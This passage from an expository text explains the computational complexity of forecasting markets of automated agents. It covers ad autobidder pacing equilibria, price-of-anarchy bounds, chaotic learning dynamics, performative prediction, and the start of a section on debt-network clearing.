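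In most models of these markets, each autobidder sets a single number, so it is much simpler than a negotiator with a million possible offers. Even so, nobody knows a fast general way to find an equilibrium when winners pay the second-highest bid, though a standard optimisation program finds one when winners pay their own bids.

### One number per bidder

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder with no financial constraint should bid her value, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. The autobidder estimates the value of an ad slot by multiplying the advertiser's value for a click by the probability that this user will click.

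If bidding full values would use up the budget too early, the autobidder multiplies all its bids by the same number between 0 and 1, called the pacing multiplier. It lowers the multiplier when spending is too fast and raises it when spending is too slow. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2021) reports that Facebook offers this method by default. As long as the other bids stay fixed, an autobidder using pacing wins the items that give the most value per dollar.

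A return target can push bids above values. Suppose an advertiser wants as much value as possible, provided that its total payments don't exceed the total value it gets. In an example from *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024), bidding true values wins two items worth 8 in total for a price of 7. A third item is worth 7 and costs 8, so an advertiser maximizing profit wouldn't buy it. The autobidder can, because the surplus of 1 from the first two items covers the loss. Multiplying every bid by 7/6 wins all three items, worth 15 in total, for 15.

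### A market with three equilibria

Let bidder $i$ value item $j$ at $v_{ij}$, and let her budget be $B_i$. A pacing equilibrium consists of a multiplier $\alpha_i$ for each bidder and a probability $x_{ij}$ that she wins each item. Only the highest bidders can win an item, and every item with a positive bid goes to someone. If $p_j$ is the second-highest bid on item $j$, each bidder must also satisfy

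$$\sum_j x_{ij}\,p_j \le B_i, \qquad \text{with } \alpha_i = 1 \text{ if she has money left.}$$

An equilibrium may require tied bidders to have unequal chances of winning. Suppose one bidder values an item at $1 and has plenty of money, while another values it at $100 but has only 25 cents. If the second bidder bids more than $1, she wins and can't pay. If she bids less, she wins nothing and has no reason to bid so low. In equilibrium both bid $1, and she wins a quarter of the time.

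Suppose a hotel and a florist each have $6 to spend. A slot on a travel page is worth $100 to the hotel and $10 to the florist, and a slot on a wedding page is worth $100 to the florist and $10 to the hotel. This market has three pacing equilibria.

| Hotel's multiplier | Florist's multiplier | Travel slot | Wedding slot | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Hotel, for $6 | Florist, for $6 | $200 |
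| 1 | 0.1 | Hotel, for $1 | Florist 60% of the time, hotel 40%, for $10 | $164 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Hotel 60% of the time, florist 40%, for $10 | Florist, for $1 | $164 |

In the second row, the hotel's high bids make the wedding slot too expensive for the florist to win every time, so the florist has to lower its multiplier. That makes the travel slot cheap, and the hotel can afford to keep bidding high. A forecaster who knew every value and budget still couldn't say which business would end up stronger. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2017) finds that revenue and total value can vary widely between equilibria, and proves that finding the best equilibrium by either measure is NP-hard.

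### How second prices carry signals

Chen and colleagues proved that finding any pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete, whether the equilibrium is exact or approximate with an error that shrinks polynomially as the market grows. Their proof turns a two-player game into a set of auctions, with one bidder for each strategy of each player. Each bidder's multiplier encodes how often the player uses that strategy, and the auction prices encode the strategies' payoffs.

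This works because a second-price winner pays an amount that depends on someone else's multiplier. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Chen and Li, 2025) uses the same effect to build a NOT gate. Bidder $u$ values an item at $1 and bidder $v$ values it at $1,000. A rich rival for another item keeps $v$'s multiplier from falling below 1/2, so $v$ always wins the first item and pays $u$'s bid, which is $1 times $u$'s multiplier. The budgets leave $v$ with 70 cents for this item. If $u$'s multiplier is 1/2, $v$ pays 50 cents, has money left, and must raise its own multiplier to 1. If $u$'s multiplier is 1, $v$ can't afford the $1 price on top of its other spending, so its multiplier must drop to 1/2, where it ties with the rich rival and can buy less of the other item.

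These results are also relevant to whether real bidding would settle down. In 2007 Borgs and others conjectured that a simple way of adjusting bids would quickly reach equilibrium in second-price auctions, as they had proved it does in first-price ones. The hardness results imply that this conjecture is false if P ≠ PPAD.

Finding an equilibrium remains hard even when a large error is allowed. In a $\gamma$-approximate equilibrium, a bidder may hold back as long as she has spent at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of her budget. Chen and Li proved hardness for every constant $\gamma$ below 1/3. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, 2026) extended this to every constant below 1, even when at most two bidders want each item. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bidder who holds back need only have spent 1% of her budget, and the problem is still PPAD-hard.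 At $\gamma = 1$ it is trivial, because nobody has to bid. Liu's proof rules out a fast algorithm assuming only P ≠ PPAD, without the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

With return targets, exact equilibria can be even harder to find, because the multipliers may have to be irrational. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* and *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) separately prove that finding one is FIXP-complete. The class FIXP covers exact fixed points of functions built from basic arithmetic, including the exact Nash equilibria of three-player games. OpenAI's GPT-6 devised the auction constructions in the first paper. A forecaster could accept an approximate answer, but *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) shows that finding one is also PPAD-hard for some constant error.

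These hardness results are all worst-case. Polynomial-time methods exist when either the number of bidders or the number of goods is fixed, and *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods* (2026) gives one for a fixed number of goods. Researchers have also proved that pacing converges in some markets where values vary smoothly from one auction to the next. But random values don't always make the problem easy, since *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) describes a family of value distributions for which even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find.

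### When winners pay their own bids

Suppose the hotel and the florist face first-price auctions instead. The hotel has $6, so it can now bid at most $6 on the travel slot, which makes its multiplier 0.06. The florist does the same on the wedding page. Each gets the slot it wants, and this is the market's only equilibrium.

In general, the first-price equilibria are exactly the solutions of a convex optimisation problem, as *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2018) proved. The problem is almost the same as the one for Fisher markets, except that bidders can keep money they don't want to spend:

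$$\max \sum_i \left(B_i \ln u_i - w_i\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \le \sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij} + w_i, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1,$$

with all $x_{ij}$ and $w_i$ at least zero. Here $w_i$ is the money that bidder $i$ keeps, and her multiplier is $B_i/u_i$. For the hotel this is 6/100. The multipliers are unique, and so are the prices, though ties can leave open who wins an item. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) extends the program to pages with several ad slots, and *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of mechanism.

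The payment rule determines how bidders react to one another. In a first-price auction, a rival's higher bid can only take items away from a bidder. This leaves her with more money, so she never has to lower her multiplier in response. In a second-price auction, the higher bid can also make her pay more for items she keeps, which may force her to lower her multiplier, and the NOT gate depends on this reaction.

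The same contrast appears with throttling, in which an autobidder leaves its bids unchanged but enters auctions only some of the time. Liu notes that first-price throttling has a unique equilibrium, which simple adjustments can find, and proves that finding an equilibrium of second-price throttling is PPAD-hard for every constant error between 0 and 1. A platform's choice of auction rule may therefore determine whether anyone can predict the outcome. Display advertising has largely moved from second-price to first-price auctions, including on Google Ad Exchange, according to *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025).

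But the first-price forecast is reliable only if the agents keep following the pacing rule, and they may have a reason to stop. The hotel pays $6 for the travel slot, where the florist bids only 60 cents. If the hotel cut its multiplier to just above 0.006, it would win the slot for about a tenth of the price. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) studies bidders who choose their multipliers strategically. There may then be no equilibrium without randomisation. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, but takes only polynomial time when the number of items is fixed.

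In second-price auctions, pacing is a good strategy for each bidder against fixed rival bids, but the resulting equilibrium can be hard to find. In first-price auctions, the pacing equilibrium is easy to find, but bidders may want to deviate from it. A platform that runs the autobidders itself can make them follow the pacing rule, though advertisers might still misreport their values or budgets.

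### A guarantee that covers every equilibrium

A platform may be able to guarantee a minimum fraction of the highest total value that any allocation could achieve, without finding any equilibrium. The price of anarchy is that highest value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* that it is at most 2 for autobidders in second-price auctions, whatever mix of budgets and return targets they have.

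The proof is short when there are only return targets. We can scale the values so that each target requires a bidder's total payments to be no more than the total value she gets. Let $W$ be the total value in some equilibrium and $W^*$ the highest possible total value. The items that go to the same bidder in the equilibrium as in the best allocation contribute at most $W$ to $W^*$.

For any other item $j$, the bidder who should have won it lost. She bid at least her value for it, because bidding up to her value can never make her overpay. The winner's price $p_j$ was therefore at least that value. If $D$ is the set of these misplaced items, then

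$$W^* \le W + \sum_{j \in D} p_j \le W + W = 2W.$$

The last step holds because bidders' total payments can't exceed the total value they get.

The argument uses only the facts that bidders bid at least their values and meet their return targets. It therefore applies to every equilibrium of every such market, including markets where finding one is PPAD-hard. It also works as a certificate, because a third party can check the proof once and then confirm the two facts from a record of values, bids and payments. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves the same factor of 2 for shopping pages where one seller can win several slots.

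The factor can't be improved in general. Suppose slot A is worth $11 to a bookshop and $100 to a bank, while slot B is worth $90 to the bookshop and nothing to the bank. Both bidders have return targets. The bookshop multiplies its values by 11 and bids $121 for A and $990 for B. The bank bids $100.50 for A. The bookshop wins both slots for $100.50, just less than the $101 they are worth to it. The bank would have to pay $121 to win A, which is worth only $100 to it, so neither bidder can do better by changing its bids.

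The total value is $101. Giving A to the bank and B to the bookshop would have produced $190, or 1.88 times as much. In the general version by Aggarwal and colleagues, the bookshop's values for A and B are $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$ and $1 - \varepsilon$, and the bank's value for A is 1. The total value is $1 + \varepsilon^2$ in the equilibrium and $2 - \varepsilon$ in the best allocation, so the ratio approaches 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

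This outcome passes the test even though the bank gets nothing, because the guarantee covers only the total, not whether an individual advertiser will gain or lose. When advertisers have budgets, the guarantee may not reflect large differences in the total either, because the proof counts each advertiser's value only up to the amount they can pay, a measure called liquid welfare. For the hotel and the florist, liquid welfare is $12 in all three equilibria, although the full value is $200 in one and $164 in the other two.

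For agents that maximise profit, many similar guarantees come from a condition that Roughgarden named smoothness. Let $W(s)$ be the total value of outcome $s$, let $s^*$ be the best outcome, and let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff, where the payoffs add up to at most $W$. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every outcome $s$,

$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda W(s^*) - \mu W(s).$$

Each term on the left is what agent $i$ would earn by switching alone to her part of the best outcome. In a Nash equilibrium no agent gains from such a switch, so the left side is at most $W(s)$, which gives $W(s) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu} W(s^*)$. Since each agent considers only one fixed switch, the same bound holds on average for any coarse correlated equilibrium, and so for any trading history in which no agent has positive regret. Autobidders with return targets don't maximise profit, so the proof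 for them relies on their spending limits.

### Why it is hard to promise more than half

Every equilibrium of a market with return targets achieves at least half of the best possible value. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to decide whether such a market has any equilibrium that achieves more than a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of that value. If P ≠ NP, no fast general method can therefore give a platform a better guarantee for its own market than one half, which it already has without any computation.

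The proof starts from a puzzle with many constraints, where it is NP-hard to tell whether all of them can hold at once or only a small fraction can. Each constraint becomes a small market like the one with the bookshop and the bank, which contributes about two units of value if the equilibrium satisfies the constraint and one if it doesn't. Finding some equilibrium of these markets is trivial, so the only difficulty is finding a good one. Approximating the highest equilibrium revenue is harder still, since if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an equilibrium with any fixed fraction of it.

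### Bids that never settle

To study whether bids settle down, Paes Leme and colleagues modelled autobidders that raise their multipliers when they have room under their return targets and lower them when they overspend:

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt} = U_i(m).$$

Here $m_i$ is bidder $i$'s multiplier, and $U_i$ is the value she gets minus what she pays. Engineers use this type of controller in both heating systems and ad bidding.

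With two bidders, the multipliers always converge to an equilibrium. But the market may have several stable equilibria, so a forecaster needs to know the starting multipliers as well as the values. With three bidders, the multipliers can cycle forever. In larger markets they can also be quasi-periodic, which means that they combine several cycles in a pattern that never exactly repeats. A market can also be built to simulate any given logic circuit, so predicting where its bids end up means working out what the circuit does.

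Cycles and quasi-periodic motion are regular enough to forecast, but chaotic bids can't be forecast over long periods. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), Anagnostides and colleagues designed a market whose multipliers closely imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behavior. Their simulations showed that tiny differences in the starting multipliers grow exponentially. If an error doubled every hour, measuring the multipliers to one more decimal place would extend an accurate forecast by only about 3.3 hours.

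That market is an elaborate construction, with items and minimum prices chosen to reproduce the circuit. When autobidders update their bids in separate steps, chaos can arise with just two bidders and two items, but only if the steps are large. A platform that runs the autobidders could avoid this second kind of chaos by making the steps smaller. It would still have to forecast which users will turn up and what they will click on, both of which the models hold fixed.

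The factor of 2 survives even if the bids never settle. At every moment, the proof above gives $W^* \le W + P$, where $P$ is the total of all payments. Under the bidding rule, $P - W$ equals $-\sum_i dm_i/dt$. If the multipliers start at 1 or more, they never fall below 1, so averaging over a period of length $T$ gives

$$\text{average } W \ge \frac{W^*}{2} - \frac{1}{2T}\sum_i \big(m_i(0) - 1\big).$$

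The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, so over a long enough period the market delivers at least about half of the possible value, whether the bids converge, cycle or behave chaotically. Gaitonde and others proved in 2023 that certain learning rules achieve half of the best liquid welfare without needing to converge. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) studies a learning rule for agents that may have both kinds of constraint and that see only the results of their own bids.

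Steering learning agents to a much better outcome is also hard. Anagnostides and colleagues required only that an autobidder eventually raise its multiplier if it builds up a large surplus over a long period. Even then, finding a sequence of bids that achieves more than about 82% of the value of the best permitted sequence is NP-hard.

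## Traders that learn from one another

An autobidder's bids can become chaotic even though it adjusts only a single number. Other trading agents adjust whole strategies. Each agent uses more of whatever has been earning the most, which changes what the other agents should do. Even if a forecaster knows every agent's learning rule, payoffs and starting strategy, there is no general method for answering some questions about where the market will end up, while other questions are easy.

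### Learning without settling

Replicator dynamics is one of the simplest models of learning, and biologists also use it to describe competing species. Let $x_i$ be the probability of using strategy $i$, and let $A$ be the table of payoffs. In the basic version, everyone uses the same mix $x$, which changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left((Ax)_i - x^{T}Ax\right).$$

Here $(Ax)_i$ is what strategy $i$ earns against the current mix, and $x^TAx$ is the average over all strategies. If agents use a strategy 20% of the time and it earns \$3 when the average is \$2, its probability grows at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time. Software agents usually learn in separate rounds. A common method, multiplicative weights, multiplies each probability by a factor that increases with the strategy's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With small steps, this method follows replicator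 dynamics closely for a while.

Suppose two agents each choose whether to trade in the morning or the afternoon. The first earns \$1 from the second if they choose the same session and pays \$1 if they don't. If they choose the morning with probabilities $p$ and $q$, replicator dynamics gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -2q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

The only Nash equilibrium is $p = q = 1/2$. But these equations keep the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ constant, and the product is largest at the equilibrium, so agents that start anywhere else never reach it. If both start with some randomness, they circle it forever.

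### A game that can run any program

A forecaster can predict that loop because it repeats, but larger games can behave in more complicated ways. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proved that for some payoff table, replicator dynamics can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The starting probabilities encode a program and its input, and the path enters a particular region of the possible strategies only if the program stops with a particular output.

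The proof starts from equations that other researchers developed to study fluid flow. These equations describe 18 variables that move on the surface of a sphere and can carry out any computation. Andrade and colleagues extended the equations so that paths from elsewhere approach the sphere, shifted the variables to make them positive, and converted the result into a game with a separate strategy for each distinct term.

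The reachability problem is to decide whether a path ever enters a given region. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If one could, we could write a program that runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicted. A general method for reachability would also decide which programs stop, so no such method exists. Whether learning agents ever get close to an equilibrium is a reachability question, and it can be undecidable. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ PPAD or any other unproved assumption, and it holds however fast computers become.

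Predicting whether the path will ever enter the region is difficult because the prediction has no time limit. If the path does enter the region, running the dynamics for long enough will show it, but there is no general way to confirm that it never will. A forecaster can, however, compute where the market will be on a fixed date, such as Friday, to any desired accuracy.

The construction is also very artificial. Its game may need as many as $\binom{76}{18} + 1$ strategies (about $1.25 \times 10^{17}$), though Andrade and colleagues think fewer would probably be enough. The starting probabilities have to encode the program's whole input, which can require unlimited precision.

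For multiplicative weights, the proof covers only computations whose length is fixed in advance, because the gap between the two kinds of learning can grow exponentially with time. It is still unknown whether learning in rounds can simulate every Turing machine. Agents on real computers have finite memory, so a closed market of deterministic agents must eventually repeat a state, which makes reachability decidable in principle. But 50 probabilities of 64 bits each have $2^{3200}$ possible combinations, so the market could run for a very long time before it repeats.

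Replicator dynamics keeps each agent's total regret below a fixed limit. Agents could therefore pass an audit for low regret even when nobody can work out where their strategies will end up.

### How often learning settles

To find out what happens in more ordinary games, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated payoff tables at random and let two simulated players learn. Each player had 50 possible moves and gave each move a score $Q_i$, updated as follows:

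$$x_i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}}, \qquad Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \text{payoff of move } i \text{ at time } t.$$

Each round, a player forgets a share $\alpha$ of its old scores, and $\beta$ determines how strongly it favours moves with higher scores. Economists have found that rules of this type approximate how people learn in experiments. Galla and Farmer also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to 0, where the payoffs are unrelated.

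Play settled down when the correlation between players' payoffs was close to −1 and memories were short. When payoffs were nearly unrelated and memories were long, play usually cycled or became chaotic. How often learning is chaotic therefore depends on these settings. Games with the same settings mostly behaved alike, except near the boundary between the two kinds of behavior.

In the most irregular games, a move could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for long periods and then suddenly become one of the most likely. An observer can learn to forecast a simple cycle by finding similar moments in the past. But when each player has 50 probabilities that all vary irregularly, close matches are so rare that no reasonable amount of data is enough.

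Adding players makes learning less likely to settle. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that with $p$ players, unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, play settles at a unique stable point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e(p-1)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, two players have to forget at least 1.6% of their scores each round, and ten players at least 4.9%. Simulations with two to five players roughly agreed with the theory, although the five-player games had only four moves each. When players' interests are aligned and their memories are long, play does settle, but where it settles can depend on where it started, as with two autobidders.

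With two players, a forecaster can use the payoff table to check quickly whether play might cycle. If the players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move, they end up either at an equilibrium without randomisation or in a cycle. For the two firms with 30 pricing rules each, the forecaster can find every such cycle by looking up 60 best replies.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, found that cycles are very common in complicated, competitive games. With ten moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of random games have none. They estimate the share of runs that fail to settle as

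$$\frac{C}{C + n_1},$$

where $C$ is the total length of the cycles, counted in moves per player, and $n_1$ is the number of equilibria without randomisation. A game with one such equilibrium and one cycle of two moves per player scores 2/3. In 1,000 random games with 20 moves, this estimate explained more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each of six learning rules failed to converge. An equilibrium may not help much if there are cycles too. According to *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026), earlier work found that players who take turns in large random games rarely reach an equilibrium of this kind even when one exists.

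Real markets aren't random, and people may have designed them in ways that avoid cycles. Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether people have done so. A platform with a profit table could check its own market for cycles.

### No rule that always reaches equilibrium

These experiments tested particular learning rules, so a better rule might still reach equilibrium every time. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers all rules that adjust players' strategies continuously, without randomness or memory of earlier play. It proves that none of these rules is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game.

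The counterexample is a variant of rock–paper–scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all possible strategies has no hole, so a learning rule that reliably brought every starting point to the loop would have to shrink a solid object onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. Some paths must therefore end up elsewhere or leave an equilibrium after reaching it. Slightly altered versions of the game cause the same problem for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

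The loop of exact equilibria exists only because certain payoffs are tied, which almost never happens in a random game. For games without such ties, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* describes a rule that always reaches equilibrium, in which the players choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they can't take the first step until they have found an equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard. The paper conjectures that if some rule always reached equilibrium and each of its steps were quick to compute, P would equal PPAD. The known hardness results don't settle this, because such a rule could take exponentially many quick steps.

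The theorem of Milionis and colleagues does not cover rules that use randomness or memory, and some random rules are almost certain to reach an approximate equilibrium eventually. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that rules with extra internal memory can learn an isolated equilibrium in which players randomise over all their strategies, but that no single rule of this kind can do so in every game.

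Limits on computing power can prevent equilibrium even when agents don't learn. A classic theorem shows that rational traders with the same prior beliefs shouldn't trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals too much about what the trader making it knows. In the December 2025 model by Li and Deng, neither agent has private information, but each must commit to a sequence of moves that repeats after a fixed number of rounds, and more powerful agents use longer sequences.

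Suppose each agent in the morning-or-afternoon game plays a sequence of moves that repeats every 1,000 rounds. The first agent could win every round by copying the second's sequence, and the second could win every round by doing the opposite of the first's. At least one of them can always gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium. If the second agent's sequence has 1,001 moves, each move in one sequence eventually meets every move in the other equally often, so neither agent can line up its moves with its opponent's. An approximate equilibrium then exists, with an error that shrinks as the sequences get longer.

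Li and Deng prove that a slight difference in power is enough for equilibrium in every finite two-player game. But the equilibrium in this example disappears again if agents can use shorter sequences than their power allows. They describe the failure to reach equilibrium as a form of trade, but the model contains no goods or prices, so it can't predict how much agents would buy and sell.

### When the learning rule makes the difference

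The learning rule can determine whether a market settles. *Learning in Markets* (Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2021) compared two rules for firms that compete to sell the same goods. The first is gradient ascent, in which a firm raises its output if producing slightly more would increase its profit, and lowers it if producing slightly less would.

Suppose $n$ identical firms sell one good. Buyers spend \$1 on it in total, and each unit costs $c$ to make. If all the firms start with output $x$, their next output is

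$$x + \eta\left(\frac{n-1}{n^2x} - c\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The equilibrium output is $(n-1)/(n^2c)$ per firm. If $y$ is a firm's output divided by this amount, the rule becomes

$$y \;\to\; y + K\left(\frac{1}{y} - 1\right), \qquad K = \frac{\eta\,n^2c^2}{n-1}.$$

Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small error by about $1 - K$, so errors shrink if $K$ is below 2. At $K = 3$, small errors double every round and alternate between too high and too low. Cheung and colleagues proved that the rule is chaotic once $K$ reaches 3.

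Suppose $K = 3$ and the firms start one millionth above the equilibrium. After 10 rounds the error is about 0.1%, and after 15 it is about 3%. After 20 rounds, doubling would make the error as large as the equilibrium output, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. By then, a forecaster who assumed the firms started exactly at equilibrium would be badly wrong.

A forecast for 100 rounds needs a starting value accurate to about 30 decimal places. Obtaining that value is difficult, but a computer can store and process it easily, so this obstacle is different from computational hardness. A platform that has the agents' exact starting numbers and copies their arithmetic, including the rounding, can reproduce the path perfectly.

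Chaos in this theorem means that uncountably many starting points have paths that repeatedly come very close together and then separate again, though these starting points may still be rare. The proof finds a cycle that repeats every three rounds, which implies chaos by a 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke. When $K$ is exactly 3, almost every path eventually approaches that cycle, with outputs of about 0.47, 3.88 and 1.65 times the equilibrium level, so a forecaster could predict these paths quite well. With other settings the paths can look much more irregular, as in Cheung and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 firms with different costs.

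Under the second rule, proportional response, each firm divides its spending among goods in proportion to the value it got from each in the last round. Cheung and colleagues proved that this converges to a market equilibrium if every firm starts by spending something on every good.

We can try it on the cloud market from earlier, without the limit on Ann's use of processor time. Ann has \$120 and values all the processor time at 90 points and all the storage at 60. Ben has \$30 and values them at 30 and 60. Suppose a point is worth \$10, so both want to spend their whole budgets. Each starts by splitting their money equally between the two.

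| Round | Price of processor time | Price of storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$75.00 | \$75.00 |
| 2 | \$82.00 | \$68.00 |
| 3 | \$83.28 | \$66.72 |
| 4 | \$85.29 | \$64.71 |
| Equilibrium | \$90.00 | \$60.00 |

In round 1, Ann gets 80% of each good, worth 72 and 48 points, so she spends \$72 and \$48 in round 2. Ben gets 6 and 12 points, so he spends \$10 and \$20. The prices keep moving towards the equilibrium because each round is a step of a standard method for solving a convex optimisation problem whose solution is the equilibrium.

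This guarantee requires the agents to ignore their own influence on prices. In a large market, they lose little profit by doing so. If each agent's budget is at most 1% of the price of any good and the goods are worth much more than they cost, no agent could raise its profit by more than about 1% by deviating. Ann supplies most of the money in her market, so she might do better with another rule.

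### Many traders, few strategies

So far the forecaster has known every agent's strategy. In practice, she may know only which strategies are in use, not how many traders use each one. Aspnes, Fischer and colleagues (2010) studied this problem in *Towards Understanding the Predictability of Stock Markets*, using a simple model first circulated in 2000.

Each trader picks a strategy at random and keeps it. Every day, the trader applies the strategy to past prices to decide whether to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The price goes up by a fixed amount if there are more buyers than sellers, and down if there are fewer.

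Suppose traders use three strategies, A, B and C, and the six possible rankings of the strategies by number of users are equally likely. Yesterday, A's users bought, B's users sold and C's users did nothing. The price rose, so A must have more users than B. Today, A's users will buy and C's will sell, so the price will rise again if A also has more users than C. Three of the six rankings put A ahead of B, and two of those also put A ahead of C. The chance of another rise is therefore 2/3.

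The general method works the same way. Each past price change gives one inequality about how many traders use each strategy. With many traders, these numbers approximately follow a normal distribution. The forecaster therefore finds how much of the distribution satisfies the past inequalities, and what fraction of that part also implies a rise tomorrow. Aspnes and colleagues proved that an algorithm can estimate the chance of a rise to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, as long as the number of strategies is fixed and the number of traders is very large.

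Prediction becomes hard if every trader may have a different strategy. Suppose there are $n$ possible traders, each present with probability 1/2. Even if we know that the chance of a rise tomorrow is either above 2/3 or below 1/3, deciding which is at least as hard as every problem in NP. In the proof, each trader stands for a true-or-false value, and three days of prices can make three traders act as a logic gate. A long price history can therefore encode a circuit whose output determines tomorrow's price.

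The traders in the hard case follow fixed schedules and never react to prices, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing who is in the market. A market where most agents run one of a few standard programs would be closer to the easy case, unless their owners' instructions made them behave differently.

### Forecasts that change the market

A forecast can also affect the market if the agents see it. Suppose a platform publishes a price forecast $f$ for processor time. Agents respond to it, and the price turns out to be

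$$60 + \rho\,(f - 60).$$

A forecast of \$60 is stable, meaning it comes true after everyone has reacted to it. If the platform starts at \$80 and always uses the last price as its next forecast, the error is multiplied by $\rho$ each time. The error falls from \$20 to \$10 and then \$5 if $\rho = 0.5$, but grows to \$22 and then \$24.20 if $\rho = 1.1$.

With one price, simple algebra finds the stable forecast whatever $\rho$ is. Finding a stable forecast can be much harder with many prices that affect one another and have to stay within limits. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem, where $\rho$ measures how strongly the forecast affects the data. When $\rho$ is below 1, repeatedly retraining the forecasting model on new data converges quickly. Finding a forecast that is stable to within an error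 of $\varepsilon$ is PPAD-complete when $\rho$ exceeds 1 by only a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, even if the reactions are linear and the model minimises squared error.

So if P ≠ PPAD, no fast method can find a stable forecast in every market where agents react strongly. The platform could avoid this problem by keeping its forecast private, as long as it doesn't act on the forecast in a way that moves prices.

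### Unpredictable paths, predictable averages

A forecaster who can't predict the path of a market may still be able to predict its averages. In the morning-or-afternoon game, the first equation can be rewritten as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2(2q-1).$$

After one full loop, $p$ is back where it started, so the right-hand side must average zero. This means $q$ averages exactly 1/2, and the same argument works for $p$. The agents never reach the equilibrium, but their average behaviour matches it.

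In most games, low regret gives only the weaker guarantee that the long-run frequencies of the agents' choices approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues point out that this can hold even when the path is chaotic. In the bargaining game, for example, talks can fail at most about 40% of the time over the long run, whatever path the agents take.

The forecaster has to check that the agents have low regret. Agents that steadily forget old scores, like those of Galla and Farmer, may not. Pangallo and colleagues tested six learning rules, and when these failed to settle, the players' expectations didn't match what happened, even on average.

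The size of price swings can be predictable too. In the model market of *Statistical mechanics of asset markets with private information*, faster learning leaves average prices unchanged but increases their fluctuations roughly in proportion to the learning rate. Galla and Farmer found that large changes in total payoffs came in bursts separated by quieter periods, much as in financial markets. After a turbulent day, a forecaster could reasonably expect another one without knowing whether prices would rise or fall. Very large changes were also more common than a normal distribution would suggest, so a forecast that assumed a normal distribution would underestimate the risk.

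If the forecaster can simulate the market, she can run the simulation many times from slightly different starting points. The time it takes for the runs to separate shows how far ahead she can predict the path, and their spread after that gives a range of likely prices. Long-run averages are less useful to someone who needs a result by a certain date, because a market where 40% of talks fail over a year could still go a whole week without a deal.

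## Debt networks and derivatives: contracts whose consequences are hard to compute

In the markets described so far, much of the difficulty came from agents responding to one another. Banks in a crisis may have no decisions left to make, because their contracts fix what each must pay in every situation. Even then, an auditor with a copy of every contract may have no feasible way to work out which banks will fail, or whether a seller has packed an investment with bad loans.

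### Clearing a network of debts

Clearing a debt network means working out how much each bank pays when some banks can't pay their debts in full. In a model that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001, a bank pays everything it owes if it has enough money. Otherwise it defaults, and its creditors share all it has in proportion to what it owes each of them. A bank's recovery rate is the fraction of its debts that it pays.

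If debts form loops, these rates depend on one another.

| Bank | Cash | Owes |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $100 million to B |
| B | $5 million | $50 million to A and $50 million to C |
| C | None | $30 million to A |

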